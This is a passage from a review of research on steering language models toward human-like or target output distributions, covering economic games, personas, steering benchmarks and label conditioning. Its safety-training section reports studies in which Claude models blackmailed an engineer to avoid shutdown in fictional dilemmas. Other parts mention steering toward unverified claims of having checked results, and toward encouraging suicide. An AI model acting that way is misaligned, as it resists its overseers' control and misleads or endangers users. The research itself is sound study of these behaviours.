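| Dilemma: cooperate first | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperate after defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust: invest | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
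| Trust: return money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum: propose equal split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Ultimatum: accept unequal split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices changed little with the payoffs. Depending on the payoffs, 18% to 43% of people cooperated first in the dilemma, compared with 94% to 100% for GPT-4o. When asked what the other player would do, GPT-4o put the chance of cooperating first at 53%, which is still too high but much closer to the human rate than its own choices were. Opinion surveys show the same gap between what a model describes and how it behaves.

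The fine-tuning data came from a utility function, a formula that scores each strategy:

utility = (1 − κ) × (expected payoff against a typical opponent) + κ × (payoff if the opponent used the same strategy).

The "rational" version has κ = 0, so only its own earnings count. The "moral" version has κ = 0.5, so its own earnings count as much as what would happen if everyone acted as it does.

In one training example, mutual cooperation pays each player 81 and mutual defection pays 38. If only one player defects, the defector gets 90 and the other gets 34. The formula uses human cooperation rates as the expected behaviour of the opponent. A rational first player calculates:

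cooperate: 0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 = 47.2

defect: 0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 = 43.7

The rational player therefore cooperates when moving first. When moving second, it responds to cooperation by defecting, which earns 90 points instead of 81. The moral player returns the cooperation. This lowers its average score by about 1.5 points against a typical opponent, but if both players used its strategy, each would average 81 instead of 62.

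Each version was trained on 400 such examples from the prisoner's dilemma, with the reasoning written out. The training strongly shifted behaviour in that game, where the rational version stopped reciprocating cooperation. It also changed behaviour in the two games that weren't in the training data.

However, the new behaviour only partly follows the formula. A player who cares only about earnings would never return money in the trust game, but the rational version did so 55% of the time. It also rejected the most unequal split in every session, although accepting paid 15 and rejecting paid 10. Even in the dilemma, it always cooperated first when its stated expectations made defecting more profitable. Lu and colleagues suggest this last error came from training on too many cases where cooperating first was best.

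The researchers didn't test a prompt that stated the same utility function. Their prompts described the model as purely self-interested or as balancing self-interest with moral concerns, without giving a formula, numerical weights or a procedure. GPT-4o still cooperated at high rates under both descriptions. The comparison is therefore between a brief description and 400 worked calculations, so it can't show how much of the difference comes from changing the model's weights.

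Models also differ in whether they cooperate more than people do, so the correction a researcher needs depends on the model. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini almost never cooperated, except by accepting offers in the ultimatum game. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that DeepSeek contributed more than people and Qwen contributed less in a public goods game, where players choose how much to pay into a shared pot.

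### A human cue in the St. Petersburg game

The St. Petersburg game tests how people value a gamble. A fair coin is flipped until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if the first heads comes on the first flip, $4 if it comes on the second, $8 on the third and so on. Each outcome adds $1 to the expected prize (1/2 × $2, 1/4 × $4, 1/8 × $8 and so on), so the expected prize is infinite, but people will pay only a small amount to play.

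In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 28 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, for the most they would pay. Most gave modest figures, with a median of $10 or $20 depending on the temperature.

The models mostly stopped resembling people when the researchers changed the game. One of the four changes limited the game to 20 flips, which makes the expected prize $21, and most models bid exactly that. Many therefore bid more than they had for the original game, even though the limited version never pays more. The other three changes let the player play 100 times, varied the player's wealth, or gave the player a low-, middle- or high-income job.

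The researchers classed each model's response to each change as human-like, as tracking a mathematical limit such as the $21, or as something in between, which gave 112 classifications. They then repeated the questions with the words "Imagine you are a human". At temperature 0, 73 classifications stayed in the same non-human category, 23 moved toward human-like behaviour and 5 moved away from it. The other 11 were human-like both times. Of the 140 bids, which include those in the original game, 86 didn't change at all, so the broad categories don't conceal many small changes.

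The cue had a larger effect when the models first calculated the expected prize, improving 41 of the 112 states. Instruction tuning also had a limited effect. Across three pairs of base and tuned Qwen models, 30 of 42 states stayed in the same non-human category.

These results show that a very short cue has little effect on most of the models. They are weaker evidence about the effect of richer descriptions of people. They also don't measure distance from a human distribution, because Huang and colleagues based their categories on earlier research and collected no human answers to the same questions.

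### Profiles based on people's behaviour

More detailed descriptions have worked better, especially when they concern behaviour related to the choice. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) simulated an ultimatum game in which the proposer divides 100 coins. They based 1,000 personas on Americans who had taken part in a study with small monetary stakes. Each persona listed one person's scores on 21 traits, such as altruism, patience and dislike of inequality, along with age, gender and country. A shorter version used six of the traits.

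The table gives Wasserstein distances from human players' behaviour, multiplied by 100. Distances for proposers and responders are on different scales.

| Model | Role | No persona | 6 traits | 21 traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Responder | 0.289 | 0.137 | 0.090 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Responder | 0.332 | 0.213 | 0.141 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Responder | 0.227 | 0.082 | 0.172 |
| GPT-4o | Proposer | 1.13 | 0.961 | 0.923 |
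| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Proposer | 1.25 | 1.08 | 1.09 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Proposer | 1.49 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

Without personas, the models accepted almost any offer above 20 coins. With personas, they rejected more low offers, and the distance for responders fell by more than half in each model's better version. Proposers improved less. Kitadai and colleagues suggest that a responder's decision depends directly on traits such as dislike of inequality, while a proposer also has to predict how someone else will react.

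The study used a temperature of zero, so nearly all the variety came from differences between personas rather than from random sampling. The variety in Manning and Horton's mixture arises in the same way. The personas and the human game data came from different groups of people, and the study didn't compare personas with fine-tuning.

Lee and Wang applied their questionnaire method to a task in which one option is preselected as the default. Llama 3.1 70B accepted the default 68% of the time without a profile and 84% of the time with a profile made up of one real person's answers to four questionnaires, close to the human rate of 88%. When no option was preselected, the model chose the same option 25% of the time without a profile and about 51% of the time with one, which is the human rate.

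The evidence is very limited, and Lee and Wang call it preliminary. It comes from one model, one task and one person's profile, and the longest prompts may have been cut off. One profile can't represent a population, so the model's closeness to the population rate could be a coincidence. The profile seems to have made the option more attractive in general. Preselecting the option raised the choice rate by 43 percentage points without the profile and about 33 with it, compared with 37 for people.

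A much larger study suggests that choosing the right information matters more than adding detail. Na, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior*, built profiles from records of public goods games, three-person bargaining and many variants of the 11–20 game. Their method works as follows:

1. List traits that earlier research links to the game.
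2. Have a language model read each participant's record and score each trait from 0 to 10, but only where the record contains direct evidence.
3. Give profiles with different traits to a second model, have it play, and compare the results with human outcomes.
4. Keep the trait that helps most, then add others as long as the match improves.
5. Test the chosen traits on new participants playing under new rules.

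In all three kinds of game, profiles with a single well-chosen trait matched human outcomes better than general-purpose personas or no profile. Profiles with every trait were not clearly better than those with the single trait, and several traits used alone gave a worse match than no profile. This may help explain why Gao and colleagues' demographic personas failed, since age and religion may reveal little about how deeply someone reasons in a game. Na and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Binz and colleagues, in which adding demographic and questionnaire information to prompts barely improved predictions of individual choices across many experiments.

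### A bias to correct or a different way of deciding

Kitadai and colleagues treat the gap between models and people as a bias that researchers can adjust. Teo argues in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* that it comes from a different way of deciding, and represents a human choice as

human choice = textbook solution + δ.

People can't fully work out most games, so they rely on shortcuts and social feelings. The resulting departure from the textbook solution is δ. Teo expects a language model's δ to be close to zero in famous games, because the model can retrieve worked solutions from its training data. A prompt can make a model act fairly or as if it feared losses, but on this view the model is retrieving examples of such behaviour and lacks the limits that cause it in people.

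Some of the evidence fits the idea that models follow textbook solutions. Most models bid exactly $21 in the shortened St. Petersburg game, and o3-mini and o4-mini played much like textbook players. But GPT-4o cooperated 97% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma, where the textbook solution is to defect. Teo's own review includes several studies in which models were more cooperative or generous than people. Gao and colleagues suggest that training on human feedback makes models more prosocial, which would make them depart from textbook solutions in their own way.

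Repeated games provide a stricter test because people learn as they play. In a public goods game with ten rounds, people typically contribute about half their money at first and less as the game goes on. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) ran this game with Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, varying the temperature, the framing and whether the model was instruction-tuned. Some settings brought the spread of choices closer to that of people, but contributions stayed flat or rose at every model size. The models also didn't cut their contributions in the last round when the prompt announced it. These are fairly old models, and Teo cites a 2026 benchmark by Affonso in which 25 models did stop cooperating in the final round.

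Critics make a similar argument about Centaur. In the two-step task, a standard psychology experiment, some people plan ahead while others repeat whatever was recently rewarded. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) accepts that Centaur reproduces the human mix of these strategies but objects that it has no explicit mechanism for planning. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a model of behaviour without cognition.

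This objection matters little if the goal is only to match a known distribution, because a model can give the right proportions for the wrong reasons. It matters more when the rules change, and the results in that case are mixed. Manning and Horton's mixture carried over to hundreds of related games. Na and colleagues' profiles also worked under new rules within the same kind of game, but profiles from one kind of game sometimes made simulations of another less accurate than using no profile.

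## Studies of how often a behaviour appears in free text and agent tasks

Free text allows too many possible responses to list, so researchers usually pick one behaviour, such as swearing or asking the user a question, and measure how often it appears. Steering can then aim both to make the behaviour more frequent and to keep the natural variety of its forms. For example, a model steered to swear more often would still swear in the ways it occasionally does without steering.

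The two aims can conflict. Xun and colleagues asked Qwen3.5-0.8B, a very small chat model, to review *The Old Man and the Sea*, and 2.5% of its responses contained an em dash. They then tried several ways of raising that share. The table also gives the KL divergence, in both directions, between the steered model's em-dash responses and the original model's, where zero is a perfect match.

| Method | Responses with an em dash | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
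|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt chosen for frequency | 99% | 23.0 | 32.9 |
| Prompt chosen for realism | 17% | 11.2 | 16.0 |
| Mixture of up to 16 prompts | 24% | 10.0 | 14.3 |
| One plain instruction | 11% | 10.6 | 12.0 |
| Steering vector | 19% | 10.3 | 10.7 |
| Fine-tuning on true examples | 18% | 0.4 | 0.3 |

The prompt that worked 99% of the time told the model to put em dashes around its section headings, and the resulting responses were very unlike the ones the model writes by default.

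### Coverage and realism

As described in the first section, the target distribution is the model's own responses, restricted to those that show the behaviour, with their relative proportions unchanged. Xun and colleagues use forward KL to measure whether the steered model still produces all the common forms of the behaviour (coverage), and reverse KL to measure whether it avoids forms that the original model would hardly ever produce (realism).

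In the earlier swearing example, the target was 60% mild and 40% crude. A steered model that always swore crudely would have a reverse KL of only 0.92, because the original model swears crudely fairly often when it swears. But its forward KL would be 29.6, even with the benchmark's cap of 50 on each response's contribution, because it would never produce the mild swearing that makes up 60% of the target. A model that gave 30% mild swearing, 20% crude swearing and 50% garbled text containing a swear word would have a forward KL of only 0.69, since it produces both natural forms at half their target rate. Its reverse KL would be very large because the original model almost never writes such garbled text.

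The scores in the table look large partly because KL divergence adds up over the tokens of a response. For a 50-token response, a reverse KL of 32.9 means the steered model makes each token roughly twice as likely as the target does.

### The 21 tasks

To build PosteriorBench (November 2026), Xun and colleagues sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 short prompts from real chatbot users. They cut every response off at 50 tokens and searched the billion responses for seven behaviours:

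- an em dash
- a Chinese character
- a particular swear word
- a mention of ChatGPT
- a mention of goblins
- phrasing such as "it's not X, it's Y"
- a word repeated at least three times in a row

A simple text search can detect each of these behaviours, so the labels are exact. From the prompts that gave at least 500 examples, the researchers chose those on which each behaviour was rarest, of median frequency and most common. In the 21 resulting tasks, the behaviour's frequency ranges from about 1 in 100,000, for mentioning ChatGPT in a story about a wrestling match, to about 1 in 10, for using a Chinese character in an answer about a Tokyo landmark.

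A steered model passes if at least 10% of its responses show the behaviour and each response takes no more computation than two ordinary ones. The researchers then compare it with 250 held-out true examples. They also count the inferences needed to build it, where one inference means generating a response, computing its probability or using it in one training step.

### Cheap prompts and expensive examples

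Prompting took little compute. Another language model wrote up to 131,072 candidate system prompts per task, and the researchers tested which worked best, but searching beyond about 100,000 inferences brought little further improvement. Steering vectors also left a large divergence from the target.

Supervised fine-tuning on true examples kept improving with more data and matched the prompts after about a million inferences. On a task that involved swearing while explaining the phrase "get sandbagged", fine-tuning had a forward KL of 3.1 and a reverse KL of 4.3 after 3.7 million inferences. The selected prompt scored about 25 on both after 19,000 inferences.

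Samples from another task illustrate this difference. When a user asks for major social networking tools, the original model mentions ChatGPT in about 1 response in 20,000. Xun and colleagues print one such response, which lists ChatGPT under AI tools. The fine-tuned model's response does the same, but the model with the selected prompt introduces itself as ChatGPT. That response also mentions the name, but someone studying why the original model brings up ChatGPT would learn little from it.

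Fine-tuning requires many model responses because true examples of the behaviour are rare. Collecting 300 examples takes about 3,000 responses when the behaviour appears in 1 in 10, and 30 million when it appears in 1 in 100,000. Xun and colleagues used three quarters of each fine-tuning budget to search for examples. With a million inferences, the median task yielded 304 examples, but the task with the rarest behaviour would yield about eight.

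Several earlier methods try to avoid this cost by learning from the partly trained model's own responses, since the behaviour should become more common as training proceeds. But on the eight tasks where the behaviour is rarest, the original model shows it less than once in 10,000 responses, so these methods have almost nothing to learn from early in training. None of the five methods did better overall than ordinary fine-tuning at the same cost.

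### Getting more from prompts

The researchers found a way to choose realistic prompts without any true examples. Let p be the original model's distribution and q the distribution under a candidate prompt, with p(S) and q(S) the shares of responses that show the behaviour under each. For each prompted response y that shows it, compute log p(y) − log q(y). Averaging these values and adding log q(S) gives

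log p(S) − reverse KL.

The first term is the same for every prompt, so the prompt with the highest score has the lowest reverse KL. The researchers adjust the scores so that a prompt can't rank first because of a few responses that scored high by chance. Across the tasks, this rule did better than choosing the prompt that produced the behaviour most often.

Mixing up to 16 good prompts, with one drawn at random for each response, improved coverage without making the responses less realistic. Manning and Horton used a similar mixture for the 11–20 game, where each prompt supplied one type of player. The researchers also blended the steered model's next-token probabilities with the original model's for the first few tokens, then let the original model finish. This reduced both divergences for every method they tried it on.

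Lowering the required frequency of the behaviour from 10% to 1%, at a budget of about 500,000 inferences, also reduced fine-tuning's average forward KL from 10.0 to 4.6 and its reverse KL from 17.2 to 7.4. Training could then stop earlier, before the model had moved so far from the original.

A steered model that stays close to the target can also help estimate how rare a behaviour is. If steering makes a response 1,000 times as likely, that response counts as one thousandth of an occurrence. With 960 responses per task, estimates from the best fine-tuned models were typically wrong by a factor of about four, and estimates from the best prompts by a factor of 20 to 90.

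### Limits of the benchmark

The main results come from one model with 0.8 billion parameters, answers of at most 50 tokens and behaviours that a text search can find. Xun and colleagues also tried prompts and steering vectors on two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, and the divergences remained high. Fine-tuning these models was too expensive to test, so nobody knows whether it would catch up at the same point on a larger model.

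They also tested the small model on answers of up to 2,048 tokens, with two behaviours that other models had to judge: claiming to have a human body and encouraging the user to commit suicide. Every method diverged further from the target than on the main tasks, partly because longer answers accumulate more divergence. A direct instruction to encourage suicide never reached the 10% threshold. Fine-tuning reached it only after many passes through 696 examples, by which time the model had overfitted to them.

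The comparison of resource use also slightly favours prompting, because it omits the model that writes the candidate prompts. The ranking depends on having this kind of target. Someone who only wants more em dashes would reasonably choose the prompt with the 99% success rate.

### Adding a concept to a model's answers

Other studies measure whether the behaviour appears and whether the text is still good, but don't compare the behaviour's forms with a target distribution. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the largest such comparison covered here, steered two instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models to include a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, in their answers to ordinary requests. Each test covered 500 concepts. For each concept, another model wrote 72 example answers that included it, and the researchers collected 72 that didn't.

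A language model gave each answer three scores from 0 to 2, for whether it included the concept, responded to the request and read fluently. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so it is zero if any of them is zero. An answer that scores 2, 2 and 1 gets an overall score of 1.5.

| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2B | Gemma 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written by another model | The input | 0.71 | 1.07 |
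| LoReFT | Activations, through a small trained module | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Full fine-tuning (20 concepts only) | All the weights | 0.68 | – |
| LoRA fine-tuning | Small additions to the weights | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, along one trained direction | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| Difference in means | Activations, along one calculated direction | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Sparse autoencoder | Activations, along one discovered feature | 0.16 | 0.17 |

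Prompting was best on the larger model and tied for best on the smaller one. The difference-in-means method takes the average activations on answers with the concept, subtracts the average on answers without it, and adds the resulting vector to the model's activations as it runs. A larger vector made the models worse at responding to the request, and in some layers a large enough vector also made the concept less evident.

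A sparse autoencoder is a network that breaks a model's activations into many separate features. Researchers label each feature with a concept and strengthen the feature to steer the model. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the method's low score is partly due to poor labels. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) labelled features by checking which became active on posts with a given tag on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They also chose a separate steering strength for each feature. With these changes, sparse autoencoders came close to AxBench's LoRA score on topics from several of the sites, but still scored below prompting.

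The comparison with LoRA is inexact because Jørgensen and Hansen used different concepts from AxBench and kept only the 50 best matches between features and labels. Prompting also scored higher on their concepts than on AxBench's, so their concepts may be easier, and LoRA might also have scored higher on them.

### Removing toxic language

The best method for adding a concept may be a poor choice for removing one. In *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) compared prompting, LoRA fine-tuning and three forms of activation steering on both tasks. They tested base and instruction-tuned versions of four small models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They tried to add concepts such as carrots, socks and colours, and to remove toxic language.

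Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering vectors at adding concepts and kept the text more fluent. Steering vectors sometimes worked on the base models, but the text often became repetitive. One model steered toward carrots wrote "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot" over and over. On instruction-tuned models, the vectors barely added the concept, and the answers mostly looked like those of the unsteered model.

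For toxic language the order reversed, and all three steering methods reduced it more than prompting or fine-tuning did. The test used prompts designed to provoke toxic answers, so other text in the same input worked against an instruction to stay polite. A steering vector changes the activations regardless of the prompt, which may be why steering did better. Steering was again weaker on instruction-tuned models, but it usually had some effect.

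Macocco and colleagues tested only one kind of removal, and they warn that more elaborate prompts might do better. They also fine-tuned their models on just 455 examples of a toxic prompt followed by a harmless continuation. The result is good evidence that success at adding a concept doesn't predict success at removing one, but weak evidence that steering vectors are generally better for removal.

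The study also measured how similar the answers were. The more successfully a method added its concept, the more alike the answers became. Some of this similarity was unavoidable because every answer had to mention the same concept, such as carrots, but some came from repetition, and fine-tuned models also copied the ornate style of their training sentences. The researchers sampled only from the most likely tokens that together had 60% of the probability, so all the methods started with less variety than the models' full distributions contain.

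Perplexity, a common check on text quality, had no correlation with fluency across the experiments. This is because it measures how unpredictable a text is to a language model, and endless repetition is very predictable. The share of distinct words in each answer tracked fluency much better, with a correlation of 0.81.

### Instructions that change an agent's habits

An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, often with tools such as web search. *AGENTHABIT* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measures agents' habits in how they work as well as in what they write. It defines 23 aspects of behaviour, such as when an agent asks the user questions and whether it cites sources. Agents work on 86 everyday tasks with a simulated user, and a language model classifies what they do. Its classifications agreed with the majority of human annotators in about 84% of cases.

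The researchers found each model's rarest behaviour on each of the 23 aspects, then added an instruction to adopt it. On average, the target behaviour's frequency rose from 3.6% to 23.0% in Gemma 4 31B and from 3.3% to 21.5% in Gemma 4 12B, though the change varied greatly between behaviours.

| Requested habit | 31B: before | 31B: after | 12B: before | 12B: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discuss something other than the request | 1.9% | 100.0% | 4.4% | 98.8% |
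| Use emoji or ornaments throughout | 16.5% | 98.4% | 3.2% | 96.5% |
| Ask questions before and after the first answer | 6.3% | 52.7% | 6.1% | 61.6% |
| Claim to have checked the result without showing how | 2.2% | 46.5% | 1.3% | 8.9% |
| Make a plan and follow it visibly | 3.7% | 8.1% | 3.6% | 31.0% |
| Cite a source for each important claim | 4.1% | 6.6% | 3.2% | 8.5% |
| Leave the main judgement open | 2.2% | 3.1% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

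The first two habits account for about 40% of the larger model's total gain. Its median gain was only 5.8 percentage points.

The default rate doesn't explain these differences. By default, the smaller model used emoji extensively and cited sources thoroughly at the same rate, 3.2% of cases each. The instruction to use emoji multiplied the odds of that behaviour by more than 800, while the instruction to cite sources multiplied them by about three. A model can add emoji to any answer, but to cite sources throughout, it must find them, keep track of them and attach them to the right claims.

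Some habits also depend on what the user does. An agent can restore a forgotten requirement after a reminder only if the simulated user gives one, and it can delay its web searches until after the first answer only if the conversation continues. The scores include tasks where the agent had no opportunity to show the habit, so a low score doesn't always mean that the model failed to follow the instruction.

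Instructions also changed habits they did not target. In the larger model, the average total variation distance was 0.29 on the targeted habit and 0.10 on the other 22. Telling the model to discuss something else moved the other habits by 0.55, since an agent that ignores the request is unlikely to do most of what the task normally requires.

The same habits tended to be easy or hard to change in both models, with a correlation of 0.91 between their gains. The two models belong to the same family, so this may not hold for models from other developers. Models' descriptions of their own habits were often inaccurate. In a separate test of 14 models, the behaviour a model named as typical was its most common one on 51% of the aspects, compared with 33% for random answers.

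### Training on another agent's work

Song and colleagues also tried to make Gemma 4 12B behave more like Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 by training it on records of Opus carrying out the 86 tasks. One version used supervised fine-tuning, and another used DPO to favour Opus's work over Gemma's own. They tested both versions on 17 new tasks and measured similarity as 1 minus the average total variation distance between Gemma's and Opus's habits.

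Gemma's similarity to Opus was 0.604 before training, 0.601 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.607 after DPO. Neither change was statistically significant. The trained models were still much closer to the original Gemma, with similarities of 0.908 and 0.932. Each set of habits came from only 51 runs, so some of the difference from the original could be chance.

Fine-tuning may have failed here because the training was very light. The supervised version was trained with LoRA for three passes over 258 records, a total of 27 weight updates. The loss also counted every token the agent wrote, including its reasoning and tool calls. Only a few of those tokens decide whether an agent asks a question or starts a search, so training could have lowered the loss without changing those decisions. The experiment doesn't show whether more data, more updates or a loss focused on those decisions would transfer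 the habits.

### How far safety training generalizes

Developers want safety training to change behaviour in situations they haven't anticipated. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*, using fictional dilemmas in which a model might, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. The target rate for such behaviour is zero, so the variety of forms it takes doesn't matter.

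Training on cases similar to the test improved the model's score on that test, but not on separate audits of its behaviour. A dataset in which the user faces a dilemma and the model gives advice worked better. In experiments on older Claude models, training on this dataset reduced the model's own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, although the examples showed it advising a user rather than facing the dilemma itself.

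The reasoning in the training answers also seems to matter. Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, an unofficial summary of the work, reports that training on good answers reduced the blackmail rate from 22% to 15%, and that adding ethical reasoning to those answers reduced it to 3%. It also reports that 3 million tokens of advice had as much effect as 85 million tokens of data resembling the test.

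A possible explanation is that the reasons apply to more situations than the actions do. A model that learns only to decline blackmail in an office story learns little about other kinds of misconduct, whereas the advice data covers many dilemmas and explains what is wrong with each bad option. This fits evidence from instruction tuning that the breadth of training data matters a great deal.

Anthropic's shorter post, also called *Teaching Claude why*, reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on the test, whereas Opus 4 did so up to 96% of the time. But even 1,000 runs with no cases would be compatible with a true rate of about 3 in 1,000, and a widely used model handles far more than 1,000 conversations.

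Success on one family of dilemmas also doesn't show that safety training generalizes reliably. In December 2026, Anthropic's Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

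## Models trained with labels that are set at test time

Label conditioning combines prompting, which leaves a model's weights unchanged, with fine-tuning, which ordinarily builds a target into them. The developer trains the model on text labelled by source, quality or outcome, and the user later chooses which label to put in the input. Because the model has learned what each label means, the label can be much stronger evidence of the target than one it wasn't trained on.

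### How training gives a label its meaning

Ordinary language-model training maximises log p(text). Training with labels maximises

log p(text | label) = Σ log p(xₖ | label, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁),

where xₖ is the text's k-th token.

Suppose a developer has survey answers from two regions of equal size. Southerners split 50/30/20 across options A, B and C, and northerners split 20/30/50. In each training step, the developer puts the tag "South" or "North" before the question, computes the cross-entropy loss on one person's answer, and adjusts the weights to lower it. At test time, the weights stay fixed, and the user puts "South" before the question and samples an answer.

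Without tags, a model minimises its loss by predicting the average of the two regions, 35/30/35. Adding tags lets one model learn both targets, because the loss is then lowest when the model predicts 50/30/20 after "South" and 20/30/50 after "North". The SubPOP models in the survey studies work this way, with labels for 22 groups.

The tags lower the best possible loss from 1.096 to 1.030. This 0.066 reduction is the only training signal for using them. If the text before the question already reveals the region, the tag adds no information, so using it does not lower the loss.

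### Control codes and desired returns

Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) applied this method to general text in *CTRL*. They trained a model with 1.63 billion parameters on 140 GB of text and began each sequence with a control code for its source, such as Wikipedia, Amazon reviews or a Reddit forum. When a prompt began "A knife", the model wrote a frightening scene after the code "Horror" and a product review after the code "Reviews". Other codes could set a review's rating, and an invented web address could set a topic and date. These samples illustrate the codes' effect but don't measure how well the text matches each source's distribution.

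A model trained only on labelled documents hasn't learned to handle prompts without labels. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) uses web addresses as labels, placing them before the training documents, and solves this problem by removing them in the last stage of training. The method made pretraining up to 33% faster, and adding a suitable address at test time reduced harmful output.

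Labels can also record how a series of actions turned out. *Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) trained a model on records of games and simulated robots. Each step in a record lists the total reward still to come, the current situation and the action taken. The model learns to predict the action from that total, the situation and the preceding steps. At test time, the user states a desired total, such as 10. If the model's first action earns 3, the label for the next step becomes 7.

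On nine sets of robot records, this method averaged 74.7 on a scale where an expert scores 100. Conservative Q-Learning, a leading method at the time, averaged 63.9, and imitating all the records without labels averaged 46.4. The results on four Atari games were mixed. The method beat Conservative Q-Learning on Breakout but scored 15 on Qbert, where Conservative Q-Learning scored 104.

Chen and colleagues also tried imitating only the most successful records. With the best cut-off, which they could find only by testing, this approach did about as well as their method on most of the robot tasks. The return label therefore seems to work much like a filter that keeps the successful records, except that the user can choose the cut-off after training.

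### Labels for good and bad text

*Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) used quality labels to train models with 124 million parameters from scratch on 3.3 billion tokens. An automatic scorer rated each sentence or line of code, and the researchers put a "good" or "bad" marker before it. At test time, they started each sample with the "good" marker.

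The experiments covered three goals: avoiding offensive language, avoiding personal information and following a style guide for Python code. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011 with markers. Deleting the low-scoring documents also worked well, but for personal information and Python style it reduced general ability more than any other method tested. With markers, the model can still learn language and facts from a low-scoring document without imitating it by default. Models trained with markers produced slightly less varied samples than ordinary models.

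The researchers then compared labels throughout pretraining with labels added later. They took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used markers for the rest. For personal information, the score is the number of items detected per character:

| When the model saw markers | Personal information score |
|---|---|
| Throughout training | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 0.0018 |
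| Last tenth | 0.0023 |

Korbak and colleagues conclude that learning the desired behaviour from the start is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. But the models that started training with labels later also saw less labelled text, so the comparison can't separate the benefit of starting early from the benefit of more labels. Even the last tenth of training is a much larger share than developers usually use for fine-tuning. The results are good evidence that a brief correction at the end is less effective than using labels from the start, at least in very small models.

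### A separate channel for labels

Two markers allow very little control, and a developer who later wants another label has to retrain the model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) instead trained Mancelle-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model, with 844 labels.

They also wanted the labels to keep their influence when other text in the input points elsewhere. An ordinary model has to guess what kind of text it is continuing:

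p(next token | text) = Σ p(next token | text, source) × p(source | text), summed over sources.

Suppose a slang word has a probability of 2% on Reddit and 0.01% on Wikipedia. After a few chatty sentences, an ordinary model might assign a 90% probability to the text being from Reddit, and so give the word a probability of 1.8%. A model trained with source labels doesn't have to infer the source when the label is set to "Wikipedia", so it can keep the word's probability at 0.01%.

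The method works as follows:

1. Use a sparse autoencoder on another model, Gemma 3 4B, to find the features active in each short segment of the training text. The researchers grouped 7,208 of these features into the 844 labels.
2. For each segment, list some labels that are present and some that are absent, and leave out the rest.
3. Process the labels in a separate network, the encoder. The part of the model that writes text can read the encoder's output but can't change it.
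4. Train the model to predict the segment's tokens from its labels and the earlier text, and also to predict the next segment's labels.
5. At test time, let the model use its own predicted labels by default. To steer it, blend these with labels for the desired concept.

The researchers also spliced unrelated segments into documents, which made the earlier text less useful for predicting what came next. This addresses the weak incentive in the survey example, because a label lowers the loss more when the context is less informative.

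They tested 100 concepts with AxBench's scoring. The main comparison was Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that they fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mancelle steered more strongly than prompting, LoRA and two kinds of steering vector did on Pythia. One kind of vector came close, but only when it was strong enough to ruin the text. Mancelle steered about as strongly as prompting did on Qwen2.5-3B and SmolLM3-3B, which had trained on more than 20 times as many tokens, but its answers were worse overall.

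Another version of Pythia received extra fine-tuning on conversations with the desired concept stated in the prompt. Its steering was stronger than Mancelle's in ordinary use, so pretraining with labels isn't necessary for strong control. Mancelle's steering weakened much less when other text in the input worked against it, but interventions in the model's internal activations weakened it about as much as they weakened other methods.

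In a smaller but stricter comparison, Mancelle-400M, with 412 million parameters, steered far more strongly or fluently than a 399-million-parameter model trained on the same data with the same recipe but without the encoder. Differences in data are therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Mancelle-3B scored 35.0% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 38.6% for the fine-tuned Pythia. Castillo and colleagues attribute its slightly lower scores to repeating the same 54 billion tokens nearly ten times. They repeated tokens partly to reduce the computation needed for labelling, which would be about half that of pretraining if every token were new. Like AxBench, the study doesn't measure how closely the forms a concept takes match a target distribution.

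### Training toward human responses in each setting

*PolyAlign* (Sai Teja, Khan and colleagues, 2026) aims more directly at human distributions. It sorts human replies in English and Chinese into buckets by language, task type, length, and whether the conversation has one turn or several. The buckets guide training, but the user doesn't set a label at test time, so the model has to infer from the conversation what kind of reply is suitable.

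The first stage, Bucket-SFT, is supervised fine-tuning with equal total weight on every bucket. Each example's weight is

(total examples) / (number of buckets × examples in its bucket).

The English training data contain 207,022 short answers to single questions but only 646 very long assistant replies. Each very long reply therefore counts about 320 times as much as a short answer.

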